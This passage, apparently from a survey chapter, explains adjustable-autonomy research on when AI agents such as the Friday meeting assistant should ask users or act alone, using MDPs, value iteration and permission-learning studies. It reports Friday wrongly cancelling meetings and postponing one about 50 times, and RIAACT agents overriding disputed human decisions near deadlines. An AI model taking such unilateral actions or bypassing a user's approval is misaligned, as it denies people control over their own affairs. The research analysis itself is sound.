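| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large meeting, user mostly listens | | | | |
| In the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |
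| At the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then acting more than doubles the value of acting without asking in four of the six situations. It gains nothing for a large meeting when the user is away from the department, where replies are slow and many people are waiting. Adding a delay after the question helps only in the top row, by 0.15 points, so these calculations give only weak support for delays. The policies that Friday computed did use delays, mostly before asking, to let the user's plans become clearer. The simpler calculations here do not capture that effect. All six of Friday's policies ended with Friday making the decision.

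The figures for asking and waiting are hard to take literally, since they include a loss of 2 × 10¹⁷ at a meeting where a good decision is worth about 15. They come from the exponential wait cost, which grows very large when replies are slow. In the worked example above, H has an expected value of about −65,000 when the mean reply time and the deadline are both one hour. Leaving someone in a meeting room for an hour is bad, but probably not thousands of times worse than deciding wrongly. If the wait cost grew more steadily, the ranking could be different, because Lemma 1 would then favour leaving the user in control in some of these situations.

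To test whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, including each member's reply rate and decision quality, and the penalty and benefit of a delay. They also varied how fast the harm from waiting grew. Every group included one agent that could decide instantly but less well than anyone else. In 70% of cases, the optimal strategy transferred control more than once.

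When the wait cost grew very slowly, most optimal strategies had a single step, which handed the decision to the best decision maker and left it there. When it grew fast, most had two steps, giving the best decision maker a brief chance to decide before the agent acted. Strategies varied most at intermediate rates, though even the longest usually had fewer than eight steps. The 70% figure depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their numbers, which may not match real offices. The pattern is more informative because it suggests that planning several handovers is most useful when waiting is harmful but not immediately disastrous.

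Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with data from Goodrich and colleagues, who had measured how the performance of robots under four control systems fell as the operator neglected them for longer. Scerri's team described each control system as a strategy, from H for a robot that the operator steers continuously to A for one that runs itself. The model's curves had the same general shape as the measured ones, with the more autonomous robots losing less performance as neglect increased. This is mild support for the model, since Scerri's team already knew the results when they chose how to represent each system.

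A fixed strategy is sometimes enough. Conditions varied little between auctions for research presentations, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner for that decision with three lines of code implementing HA. The auctions could run for days, and when the researchers replayed old ones, the new code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the planner had.

### When the agent cannot simply act, or need not simply wait

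Taking a decision back from a human helps only if the agent can then act acceptably on its own. A car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads cannot keep control when the mapped road ends. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) plan this handover as a series of increasingly persistent messages to a driver who may be distracted. The car's sensors observe the driver imperfectly, so they model the problem as a partially observable MDP. The planner tracks the time remaining, the last message and the driver's likely state, and tries not to annoy the driver unnecessarily. If the driver does not take over, the car pulls over.

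Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always stop safely, and they report no tests with drivers. Still, pulling over in their design is only a fallback for when the driver does not respond, whereas Friday's A is both the fallback for a silent user and a real attempt at the right decision. A meeting assistant could also have a separate fallback. For example, it could tell the others to start but make no promise about whether its user will come.

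Other agents can do useful work while they wait. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent buying supplies for a manager might be missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can ask the manager and meanwhile compare prices, which does not depend on the answer. When the agent has more of this independent work, asking sooner can be better, because the reply may arrive before the agent needs it.

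That agent can also look for the answer in old orders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old orders contain the requirement, and each search finds it half the time if they do. The chance that the next search succeeds is 25% at first, 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so the agent eventually does better to ask. Wang and colleagues penalize notifying the manager separately from the time the manager spends answering, so a question that the agent withdraws still carries a penalty, but a smaller one than an answered question. This model has no equivalent of Friday's A, because the agent cannot finish until it has the missing fact.

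Friday's users also move around, but a strategy planned from a single reply time does not account for this. If the user leaves the office two minutes after Friday asks, the mean reply time rises from five minutes to an hour. In the worked example, Friday should then act immediately, although the original plan gave the user almost five minutes more. To respond to such changes, Friday needs a rule for choosing its next step in every situation it might reach.

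## Computing the policy with a Markov decision process

The policy of a Markov decision process (MDP) provides that rule. Scerri and colleagues modeled the handover problem as an MDP by specifying its states, actions, transitions and rewards.

A state records who has control of the decision, what time it is and whether anyone has replied. It also records what the team originally expected, what it expects now and what the agent thinks will happen. These can all differ. For example, a meeting might have been due at 3:00 and the user might have asked for a delay until 3:15, while Friday believes the user won't arrive until 3:30.

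In each state the agent can make the decision itself, hand it to someone else, wait, or delay the activity. While the user has control, the chance of a reply in each time step comes from the user response model. If a user at a workstation takes five minutes on average to reply, the chance of a reply in any one-minute step is about 18%. A delay takes no time in the model and, as before, sets the clock back. The process ends with a reply or at the deadline.

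The reward adds the quality of the decision when somebody makes it and subtracts the wait cost of each step and the cost of each delay. These are the quantities from the strategy equations, divided into steps, so the policy with the highest expected reward is also the best transfer-of-control strategy.

### Working backwards

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 6. After Friday asks, the user has a 0.5 chance of replying in each time step. Waiting loses the team 1 in the first step, 1.5 in the second and 6 in the third, because by then people are sitting in the meeting room. If the user still hasn't replied after the third step, Friday must decide.

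It is easiest to start at the end. After three waits, Friday must act, which is worth 6. After two waits, Friday can act, which is again worth 6, or wait again, and the value of waiting depends only on numbers already known. The same calculation then works for the step before. Each row of the table counts only what happens from that point on.

| Waits so far without a reply | Act now | Ask, or keep waiting | Best choice |
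|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | not available | Act |
| 2 | 6 | −6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 2 | Act |
| 1 | 6 | −1.5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5 | Wait |
| 0 | 6 | −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 7.25 | Ask |

The best policy is to ask, wait once more if there is no reply, and then take control back. It is worth 7.25, compared with 6 for acting at once. Committing in advance to all three waits would be worth 6.25, so most of the benefit of asking depends on being able to stop waiting early.

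The table can also cover a user who moves around. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a user who hasn't replied after the first wait has left the office, which cuts the chance of a reply to 0.1 per step. If the user has left, waiting again is worth only 4.9 and acting is worth 6, so Friday should act. The state after one wait is then worth 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.4, and asking at the start is worth 7.2 instead of 7.25. Friday still asks first, and the table already includes the action to take if the user leaves.

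### Why one backward pass is not always enough

If Friday can also postpone the meeting, at a penalty of 1, doing so sets the clock back to the start and leaves the question open. The value of the state after two waits then depends on the value of the starting state, which in turn depends on the value of the state after two waits, so the calculation no longer has a last step to begin from.

*Value iteration* solves this by starting with a guess for the value of every state and improving it repeatedly. On each pass, the value of a state s becomes the value of its best action a, using the previous pass's values for the states s′ that might come next:

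V_new(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′)]

R is the immediate reward and P is the transition probability. The passes continue until the values stop changing, and the policy is then to take the best action in each state.

Starting from the values in the table, postponing after two waits is worth 7.25 − 1 = 6.25, which is more than the 6 from acting. That raises the value of the state after one wait from 6.5 to about 6.63, and the value of asking from 7.25 to 7.31. Postponing then becomes slightly better again, and after a few more passes the value of asking settles at 7.33.

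The resulting policy is absurd, however, because Friday postpones the meeting and starts again whenever two waits pass without a reply, and it never acts alone no matter how many times this happens. An early version of Friday did something similar in real life, postponing one meeting almost 50 times by five minutes each. The rule it had learned from examples did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

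The arithmetic is right, but the state doesn't record the number of postponements, so the model applies the same penalty to each one. If the state included that count and the second postponement had a penalty of 2, Friday would postpone at most once, and asking would be worth 7.31, almost as much as before.

### Friday's model of a meeting

Friday's model for meetings had 2,800 states per meeting, mostly because Scerri and colleagues divided time very finely. The model included the user's location and the probability that the user would move in each interval, for example from the office to the meeting room.

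The reward included a value for getting a reply from the user and a penalty for interrupting the user with the message. It also included a value if the meeting took place, plus an extra amount if the user attended. A lateness penalty covered the time others spent waiting for the user. The rescheduling penalty depended on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and the time left before the original start. It became infinite at the fourth delay, so Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times.

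Friday valued a decision by averaging over what the user might do next. For a fifteen-minute delay, for example, it weighed the chance that the user would arrive at the new time against the chance that the user would arrive at the original time and find that everyone else had left.

### Seven months in an office

Ten people in the research group used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. If repeated delays of one meeting are counted once, Friday made at least half of the delays on its own for most users, and people made the rest.

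The agents also chose the presenter for seven research meetings, five of them without human involvement. The other two had unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

The early version of Friday made four memorable mistakes. Besides the 50 delays and the cancelled research meeting, it cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Scerri and colleagues report that none of these recurred after they introduced the MDP. Wrong cancellations now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. One long delay scored better than many short ones. When Friday's own decision was likely to be poor, it could gain time instead of guessing once a timer ran out. The remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

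This is decent evidence that the new version was better than the old one in the same office, but weaker evidence that the MDP was responsible. The improvement may instead have come from the costs that the researchers put into the MDP after seeing what went wrong, since the old version had none. The share of delays that Friday made alone also doesn't measure how many of them were right, and Scerri and colleagues say that it was hard to judge whether decisions were optimal because user feedback was subjective. At least three of the users had built the system and were probably more forgiving of it than strangers would be.

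People also adapted to the agents. Some users preferred to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. That changes the arrival times an agent would use to estimate how punctual its user is.

### How the policy changes with the weights

Someone has to choose the cost weights, so it matters how much the policy depends on them. Scerri and colleagues varied one weight at a time, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, delay, or announce that the user was or wasn't coming.

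The most interesting result was that Friday asked most often when the cost of changing the team's plans was intermediate, and less often when it was low or high. One might expect an agent to consult its user more as this cost rises, since a mistaken delay does more harm.

An example shows why this doesn't happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user will be late. If the user is late and the meeting hasn't been delayed, the team loses 10. Delaying the meeting loses c, whether or not the user needed the delay. Without asking, Friday can delay and lose c, or leave the meeting alone and lose 5 on average. If the user says whether they will be late, Friday can delay only when necessary and lose c/2 on average, as long as c is below 10.

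| Loss from delaying the meeting | Expected loss without asking | Expected loss with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (delay) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 (delay) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 (either) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 (leave it) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5 (leave it) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 5 (leave it) | 5 | 0 |

When the penalty for delaying, c, is small, Friday can delay without asking. When c is very large, Friday shouldn't delay even if the user is certain to be late, so the user's answer wouldn't change the decision. If asking a question carries a penalty of 2, Friday should ask only when c is between 4 and 6. The user's knowledge is most useful when Friday's two options have nearly equal expected value.

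Friday also asked most at intermediate values when Scerri and colleagues varied the weight given to keeping teammates waiting, but for slightly different reasons. When the weight is low, Friday's mistakes do little harm. When it is high, Friday may decide poorly, but asking is too risky because the user might not reply. Giving teammates' time more weight also made a third delay worthwhile in some states, despite its heavy penalty.

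A third test varied the value of the meeting without the user. The policy was much less stable in this test, because that value affects both the value of Friday's actions and how well Friday can expect to decide. The final test varied the mean reply time and the cost of a question. Friday asked more when questions had a low cost and replies were fast, as one would hope. The number of states in which it asked fell quite suddenly once the mean reply time passed a certain point, and changed little before or after that.

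The weights in use were 2 for changing plans, 1 for teammates' waiting time and 0.25 for the meeting without the user. All three lay in regions where small changes made little difference. This is reassuring for that office, but in other regions a small error would change the policy a lot, and another office's weights might lie in one of them. Counting states is also a rough measure, because a change in 100 states that never occur doesn't matter, while a change in the single state "five minutes to the meeting, user at desk" could affect users every day.

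### Shorter deadlines and fallible users

One objection to this kind of model is that it divides time into steps. With long steps, the agent may miss the best moment to act. Shorter steps increase the number of states, because the model has to repeat every other feature of the situation for each step.

The problem is fairly mild for office meetings. In the earlier example with a five-minute mean reply time, Friday should take the decision back after 6.9 minutes, for an expected value of 7.6. If it could act only every five minutes, it would lose less than 0.1. With twenty-minute steps, though, asking would be worth slightly less than 6, so Friday would never ask and would lose 1.6. The loss depends on how long a step is compared with how quickly people reply and how quickly waiting becomes harmful.

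Another objection is to the assumption that any reply is correct. This isn't quite true even for meetings, because people are optimistic about traffic, and in an emergency it can be badly wrong. Earlier simulations of firefighting showed that a human commander's advice sometimes made a team of software agents do worse, because the commander could see the whole city but not what each fire engine was facing.

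*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008), short for Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time, addresses both problems. Its planner uses a time-dependent MDP, which takes time out of the list of states. In each state, every action has a curve showing its expected value against the time left before the deadline. The best action changes where two curves cross, which can be at any moment. Each action has a range of possible durations instead of taking one step.

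The states record whether the human or the agent has control and, once one of them has decided, whether the other agrees. A human decision counts as inconsistent if the agent believes the decision would substantially reduce the team's result. The agent can then carry out the decision anyway or try to resolve the disagreement, which takes an uncertain amount of time. A decision carried out after the deadline earns nothing.

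In the main example, six agents and a human divide fire engines among several fires, and the reward is the number of buildings saved out of ten. An agent's decision saves 6 buildings if the human agrees with it and 5 otherwise. A human's decision saves 7.5 if the agents agree and 6 otherwise. The paper gives these last two numbers the other way round, apparently by mistake, since resolving a disagreement would then reduce the number of buildings saved. Resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five.

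With these numbers, if the human has control and more than 3.6 seconds remain, the human should make the decision. After that, the agents should take control back, because a quick decision of lower quality is better than none. If the human disputes a decision by the agents, the agents should try to resolve the dispute only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. Agreement would save just one more building, while running out of time would lose all five, so the agents need about a five in six chance of finishing in time to justify trying.

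Schurr and colleagues then tested the planner, RIAACT, in a more detailed disaster simulation. A simulated human had made a decision that the agents disputed, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control and an even chance that the agents' objection was useful. The researchers compared RIAACT's policy with always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, averaging over 50 runs for each of five assumptions about how long resolving the disagreement takes. RIAACT saved more buildings than both. Its advantage was smallest when a resolution took twelve seconds on average with a standard deviation of two, which leaves about a 5% chance of finishing in time, but was still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

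These results show that planning for disagreement can help if disagreements work as the model assumes. They don't show how to resolve a disagreement, because Schurr and colleagues deliberately left the method open and modeled only its duration and outcome. They also simulated the human, so the 50% chance that an objection was useful was an input to the experiment rather than a finding about people.

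For Friday, the idea applies to replies that make predictions but not to those that state preferences. Suppose the user writes "I'll be on time" ten minutes before the meeting, from forty minutes away. Friday has good reason to question this prediction and enough time to do so. If the user instead writes "start without me", Friday's sensors provide no grounds for disagreement, since the user is the authority on whether they want to attend.

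A partially observable MDP can represent the user's hidden intentions, which continuous time doesn't address, but computing its policy is much harder. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) made two of the fastest exact algorithms about ten times faster. Meeting rescheduling was one of their applications.

A designer can also protect against a poor model of the user by changing the planner's objective. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system strong if it always stays in a safe state, even when the person it depends on is late or makes mistakes. The planner puts keeping the goal reachable ahead of reducing costs. A Mars rover does something like this when it keeps its battery charged while waiting for instructions from Earth. In Friday's case, postponing a meeting usually leaves the goal reachable and cancelling it may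 not, so such a planner would avoid cancelling without an answer, even if cancelling looked better on average. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about people, in particular that they will eventually respond.

### The numbers people had to supply

Value iteration finds the best policy for its inputs, and people supplied most of the inputs for Friday. Scerri and colleagues hand-set the reward weights, the penalty for each type of message and the limit on delays. They also estimated how much better the user's decisions were than Friday's. The mean reply times were rough figures for the whole group, although one person may answer every message at once and another may check a handheld twice a day.

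Errors in these numbers can remove the whole benefit of asking. In the three-step example, waiting another step is worthwhile when the chance of a reply, multiplied by the 4 points gained from the user's better decision, exceeds the points lost by waiting. At a 0.5 chance, the gain is 2, which exceeds the loss for each of the first two waits but not the third. If the real chance is 0.1, the gain is only 0.4 and Friday shouldn't ask at all. If Friday still used 0.5, it would ask, wait twice and then act, for an expected value of 4.4, compared with 6 for acting without asking.

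Chalupsky and colleagues report that Friday learned some of the probabilities, such as the chance that its user would arrive on time, and that they planned to extend learning to personalize the agents further. Such probabilities are relatively easy to learn because Friday finds out afterwards whether the user arrived on time. It gets no such feedback on how many points an unwanted cancellation was worth to its user. The reward also had no separate term for decisions that a particular user wanted to make in person, though users could write rules forbidding Friday to act alone in certain states. Scerri and colleagues warned that an agent might need a very large number of interactions to learn such things by itself, and it would be making real decisions about people's meetings while it learned.

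## Learning preferences from answers and permission decisions

Before setting Friday's weights by hand, Scerri and colleagues tried to have it learn from its users' answers. Whenever a decision came up, that version asked what the user wanted to do and whether Friday should make such decisions alone in future, so that it could learn both parts of the user preference model.

### Friday's two decision trees

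*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the dialog box, which showed the problem with the meeting, listed possible repairs such as a five-minute delay, and had a checkbox for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. Friday stored each answer with about a dozen facts about the situation, including the user's seniority and current location and the meeting's time, place and number of attendees.

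Friday passed these records to C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. C4.5 finds the fact that best separates the records by answer, splits them on that fact, and repeats this within each group until most records in a group have the same answer. The resulting tree is a series of nested questions, such as whether the user is outside the building and whether more than five people are attending, with a prediction at the end of each path.

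One decision tree predicted which action the user would choose, and a second predicted whether the user would let Friday act alone. If the second tree predicted that the user would, Friday took the action the first tree predicted. Otherwise, Friday asked the user. Scerri's team borrowed the approach from CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler that had used C4.5 successfully.

Five people tried the system for two weeks, and the team reported results for two of them. The first user supplied 20 examples. Friday stopped making errors for this user after ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. The second user supplied 10 examples and tended to choose a different repair for each meeting. Friday kept making errors, and this user gave it no autonomy.

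The researchers thought the second user was suspicious of Friday's predictions. If so, that user's checkbox answers partly reflected trust in Friday's accuracy. Someone who withholds permission for that reason may give it once the predictions improve, but someone who likes to handle the division director personally will not. An agent that learns from permission answers should probably record its accuracy at the time of each answer, so that it can tell these two kinds of user apart.

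The team later added a five-minute timeout, which made Friday act alone on exactly the decisions it had learned to leave to the user. Friday's four memorable mistakes had three overlapping causes.

**Over-generalizing from few examples** led Friday to cancel the meeting with the division director and to volunteer Tambe for the unwanted presentation. The ten or twenty meetings used to build a tree may include none like the one with the director, so the tree treats that meeting like whichever group it falls into.

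**Ignoring the severity of errors.** When the timeout forced Friday to choose, as with the research meeting and the presentation, it used the most likely answer from the outcome tree, regardless of how bad a mistake would be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants to cancel and a 40% chance that the user wants a delay. If a correct action gains 10, a wrong cancellation loses 30 and a wrong delay loses 2, cancelling averages −6 and delaying averages 2.8. Friday should delay, even though cancelling is more likely to be correct.

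According to Scerri and colleagues, Friday was applying its learned rule correctly when it postponed one meeting almost 50 times. The rule assessed one delay at a time without planning ahead, so Friday could not find the single longer delay that would have annoyed everyone less.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that C4.5 might eventually have learned rules that balanced the costs and handled uncertainty and the special cases, but only with a very large amount of training data. More examples would help most directly with over-generalizing. For the other two causes, it is much quicker to give the costs to a planner and have the learner supply only probabilities. The Markov decision process that replaced the trees made this possible.

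### How many answers an agent needs

A learner that supplies only a probability can be very simple. Each time Friday asks the user, it can record whether the answer matches its prediction, and use these records to estimate p, the chance that its next prediction will be right. Friday then compares p with the threshold for acting without asking.

A standard way to do this uses a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate of agreement is. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Every agreement adds 1 to a, and every disagreement adds 1 to b. An agent that knows nothing can start from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After n agreements in a row,

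p = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The number of answers Friday needs depends on the stakes. In the earlier example with a 2-point question, the threshold was about 0.83 when a mistake lost 2 points and 0.95 when it lost 30. From a uniform prior, Friday needs 5 agreements in a row to pass the lower threshold and 19 to pass the higher one.

Friday can reach that point sooner if it has data on how similar users have answered. If their record justifies a Beta(9, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.9, their decisions count as much as eight agreements from the new user.

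| Starting point | Agreements in a row to pass 0.83 | Agreements in a row to pass 0.95 | Agreements to pass 0.95 after one disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), no information | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Beta(9, 1), from similar users | 0 | 11 | 30 |

The borrowed prior makes Friday more likely to act alone when it shouldn't. Suppose a user would agree with Friday only 80% of the time, well short of 95%. The chance that this user agrees 19 times in a row is 1.4%, but the chance of 11 in a row, which is enough with the borrowed prior, is 8.6%. Friday is therefore about six times as likely to start acting alone after a lucky run of agreements. For low-stakes decisions, the borrowed prior would let it act without ever having asked.

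These numbers hold only if the new user resembles the others, the chance of agreement stays fixed, and each answer is a separate, considered choice rather than a reflexive approval. All the answers must also concern the same kind of decision, which is the hardest condition to meet. If Friday counts all meetings together, 19 agreements about informal chats make it 95% sure that the user will agree about a meeting with the division director. Counting each kind of meeting separately avoids this but requires another 19 answers for every kind, and the first user in the two-week trial supplied only 20 examples in total.

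Friday can count permissions in the same way. Suppose it assigns a 97% probability to the user wanting a particular outcome. A mistake loses 30 points, and acting alone loses an extra 10 if the user wanted to make the decision. Acting is then worth 8.8 minus 10 times the chance that the user wanted to decide, while asking is worth 8, so Friday should act only if that chance is below 8%. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 11 permissions in a row to bring the chance below 8%, in addition to the evidence about the outcome.

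### Pooling answers across users

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant, to find out how much other people's decisions can help. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing personal data with a tool. In a typical scenario, the user asks for last year's tax filing and a tax program requests their Social Security number. The scenarios came from a set of 65 covering eight areas, from entertainment to finance. In five of each participant's questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not require.

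Participants could tell the assistant to always share the data, share it once but ask next time, refuse once but ask next time, or never share it. In entertainment and smart-home scenarios, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. An agent could therefore treat most entertainment requests as one kind of decision, but it would need much finer categories for financial requests.

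Wu and colleagues predicted these decisions with two methods and combined them. The first was in-context learning, in which a language model works from examples in its prompt without retraining. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini each participant's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The model predicted whether the person would allow a new request and output its confidence in that prediction.

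The other method was collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until they reproduce the known decisions. People who have answered alike end up with similar lists, so one person's answers can fill gaps in another's. Unlike a language model, collaborative filtering cannot predict anything about a type of data that is absent from the known decisions.

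Wu and colleagues combined the two methods by adding the collaborative filter's most confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests, to the language model's prompt as extra examples. Adding all of the filter's predictions made the results worse.

| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy on confident predictions | Share of requests with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
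| In-context learning | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The paper also reports that the combined method leaves 74.1% of requests undecided at the confidence level where its accuracy is 94.4%. Out of 100 requests, the assistant would settle about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and pass the other 74 to the user. If it settled all 100, it would get about 15 wrong.

Once the assistant has a user's own decisions, pooling data across users raises accuracy across all requests by only 0.7 percentage points. Pooling helps more in choosing which requests to settle without asking. Collaborative filtering alone worked best for this, and the language model's stated confidence worked less well.

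The user's own history made a larger difference. With no earlier decisions, the combined method was right 66.9% of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%, and the full history of four to sixteen queries raised it to 85.1%. One query can involve several types of data, so four queries may contain many more than four decisions. A user's age, education and attitudes are evidently a poor substitute for their earlier decisions. An assistant that allowed every request would have scored 69.3%, slightly better than the method did with no history.

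All these accuracy figures cover only "always" and "never" answers, because Wu and colleagues dropped both "ask me next time" options. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers were "ask me next time". The researchers also excluded anyone who answered "always" or "never" in fewer than five scenarios, which left 181 people and 7,563 decisions.

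The 85.1% therefore measures how well the method predicts a standing instruction when the person was willing to give one. The method has no equivalent of Friday's permission tree. An assistant using it could correctly predict, with high confidence, that a user would allow a payment, yet still bypass that user's wish to approve each payment personally.

### Sharing too much and refusing too much

Accuracy also counts two very different mistakes equally. The combined method shared 15.2% of the data participants had refused to share and withheld 14.8% of the data they had allowed. Participants allowed sharing more than twice as often as they refused it, so the method made roughly 350 wrong disclosures and 780 wrong refusals.

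A wrong refusal is often a nuisance, since the user can notice that the booking failed and supply the missing detail, but a user can't take back a passport number sent to a dishonest website. If a wrong disclosure is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the method does more harm at these error rates than an assistant that refuses everything. Allowing everything is more accurate than the no-history method, but it discloses all the data participants wanted to keep private, while the no-history method discloses 30.6% of it.

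The assistant needs different thresholds for sharing and refusing when one mistake is more harmful than the other. Suppose a wrong disclosure loses 10 points, a wrong refusal loses 1, and a question loses 0.5. The assistant should share the data if the chance that the user would allow it is above 95%, refuse if that chance is below 50%, and otherwise ask. It therefore needs much stronger evidence to share than to refuse. Wu and colleagues used a single confidence cutoff for both decisions in their test, though they suggest setting cutoffs for individual users and areas of life.

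The method still refuses too readily. When participants had agreed to share payment details, it wrongly refused 87.5% of the time, which would frustrate people using it in a shopping assistant.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. The method was right 97.6% of the time for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse in social, finance and shopping tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the method carried this person's habits over from one group of tasks to the other, the same mistake Friday made with the division director. Other people's data doesn't necessarily correct such errors, because the language model tended to follow the collaborative filter's recommendation even when it was wrong.

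### Learning from the people who were asked

Agents can learn more from each answer if they know how permissions depend on one another. For example, an agent can't place an order unless it is allowed to add items to a cart and use the credit card. If the user refuses access to the card, the agent doesn't need to ask about placing orders.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, build this into a neural network called PATH. From facts about the user, PATH estimates the probability q that the user would grant a permission if they had already granted everything it requires. It then multiplies q by the probabilities of the required permissions:

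p(order) = q(order) × p(cart) × p(card)

If q is 0.8, and the probabilities for the cart and the card are 0.9 and 0.5, the probability for the order is 0.36. The result cannot exceed the probability for the card, so PATH never predicts that a user would allow the order but refuse the card. In a simulation with 171 permissions, a method that predicted each permission separately made contradictory predictions of this kind for 5.7% of them.

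Real users answer only a small fraction of the questions an agent might ask, so Cui and colleagues hid 65% of the simulated decisions. PATH still ranked granted permissions above refused ones slightly more reliably than the next-best method, scoring 0.901 against 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The missing decisions cause a more serious problem if the users who were never asked would have answered differently from those who were. Suppose 40 out of 100 users have let an agent shop for them and so have been asked to approve a payment, and 32 of them said yes. The other 60 have never let an agent shop, and only 12 of them would say yes. The approval rate in the agent's records is 80%, but the true rate across all 100 users is 44%. If the agent uses 80% as its prior for a new user, it will start out far too confident that the user will approve. Collecting the same kind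 of data from a million users would make the agent more certain of this estimate without correcting it.

Cui and colleagues prove a limit on PATH's error that includes a term for this bias. The term does not shrink as the number of users grows. It vanishes if users who were not asked a question would have answered it the same way as users with the same recorded features who were asked. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice. In the simulation with 171 permissions, they chose the starting points for the hidden decisions at random, so the result doesn't show how well PATH works when the bias is present. An agent's developers could measure the bias by occasionally asking a random sample of users a question they would not normally see, though this would add some interruptions.

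### How language-model agents store preferences

Language-model agents mostly keep what they learn about a user in written notes, a searchable store of past interactions, or trained weights. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs.

Written notes are popular because a language model can read them directly. After a conversation, the agent might write "prefers short delays to cancellations". Mem0, one system in the survey, compares each new piece of information with its existing notes, then adds, updates or deletes a note or makes no change. Xu and colleagues warn that such stores can accumulate redundant or invented content when a language model writes the summaries.

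A short note also omits the evidence behind it. The note "Prefers short delays" is the same after one answer as after nineteen, but by the counting method above, one agreement supports a probability of 0.67 and nineteen support 0.95. An agent that has only the note cannot apply a threshold properly. The agent would do better to store how often the user agreed, in what situations, and whether the user allowed it to act alone.

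Retrieval keeps more of that detail. The agent stores individual interactions, usually as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the ones most similar to the current case. But two cases can be similar in content even when the user wants different things in each. A search for past decisions about a 3:00 meeting with the division director will probably find other 3:00 meetings. Xu and colleagues call it a persistent challenge to find content that fits both the topic and the user's preferences.

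Storing preferences in the language model's own weights takes up little space, but such preferences are hard to update and often require retraining. Some systems train a much smaller set of weights for each user instead. They describe a possible response x by several features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which they learn from everyone's data, and score it for user u as

R_u(x) = w_u1 φ₁(x) + w_u2 φ₂(x) + …

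Only the weights w are specific to each user, so a few answers may be enough to estimate them. Sharing the features across users is another form of pooling, and it works badly for a user who cares about something the shared features don't capture.

Whatever the format, the agent has to decide which other cases each answer applies to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Janus, a system whose permission assistant turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

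Commercial agents often do not learn permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The review found that the commercial agents often make users either approve actions by hand or let a language model decide, with little transparency or control.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that learns from its user's decisions and keeps two separate records. Hedwig stores corrections and instructions as short notes, and puts the relevant ones in the language model's prompt. Approvals and denials instead train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns 13 features of a proposed action into a score. The features include the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The score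 determines whether Hedwig proceeds silently, proceeds but lists the change in a summary, or stops to ask. The language model never sees the score, so it cannot argue itself past the threshold. (Hedwig also uses the developer's edits and corrections, which nobody asked for, as evidence.)

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned each developer's preferences from 20 synthetic decisions, while Claude Code received them as written rules. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked to approve four of the operations and the permissive developer none.

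| Developer and agent | Required questions asked | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
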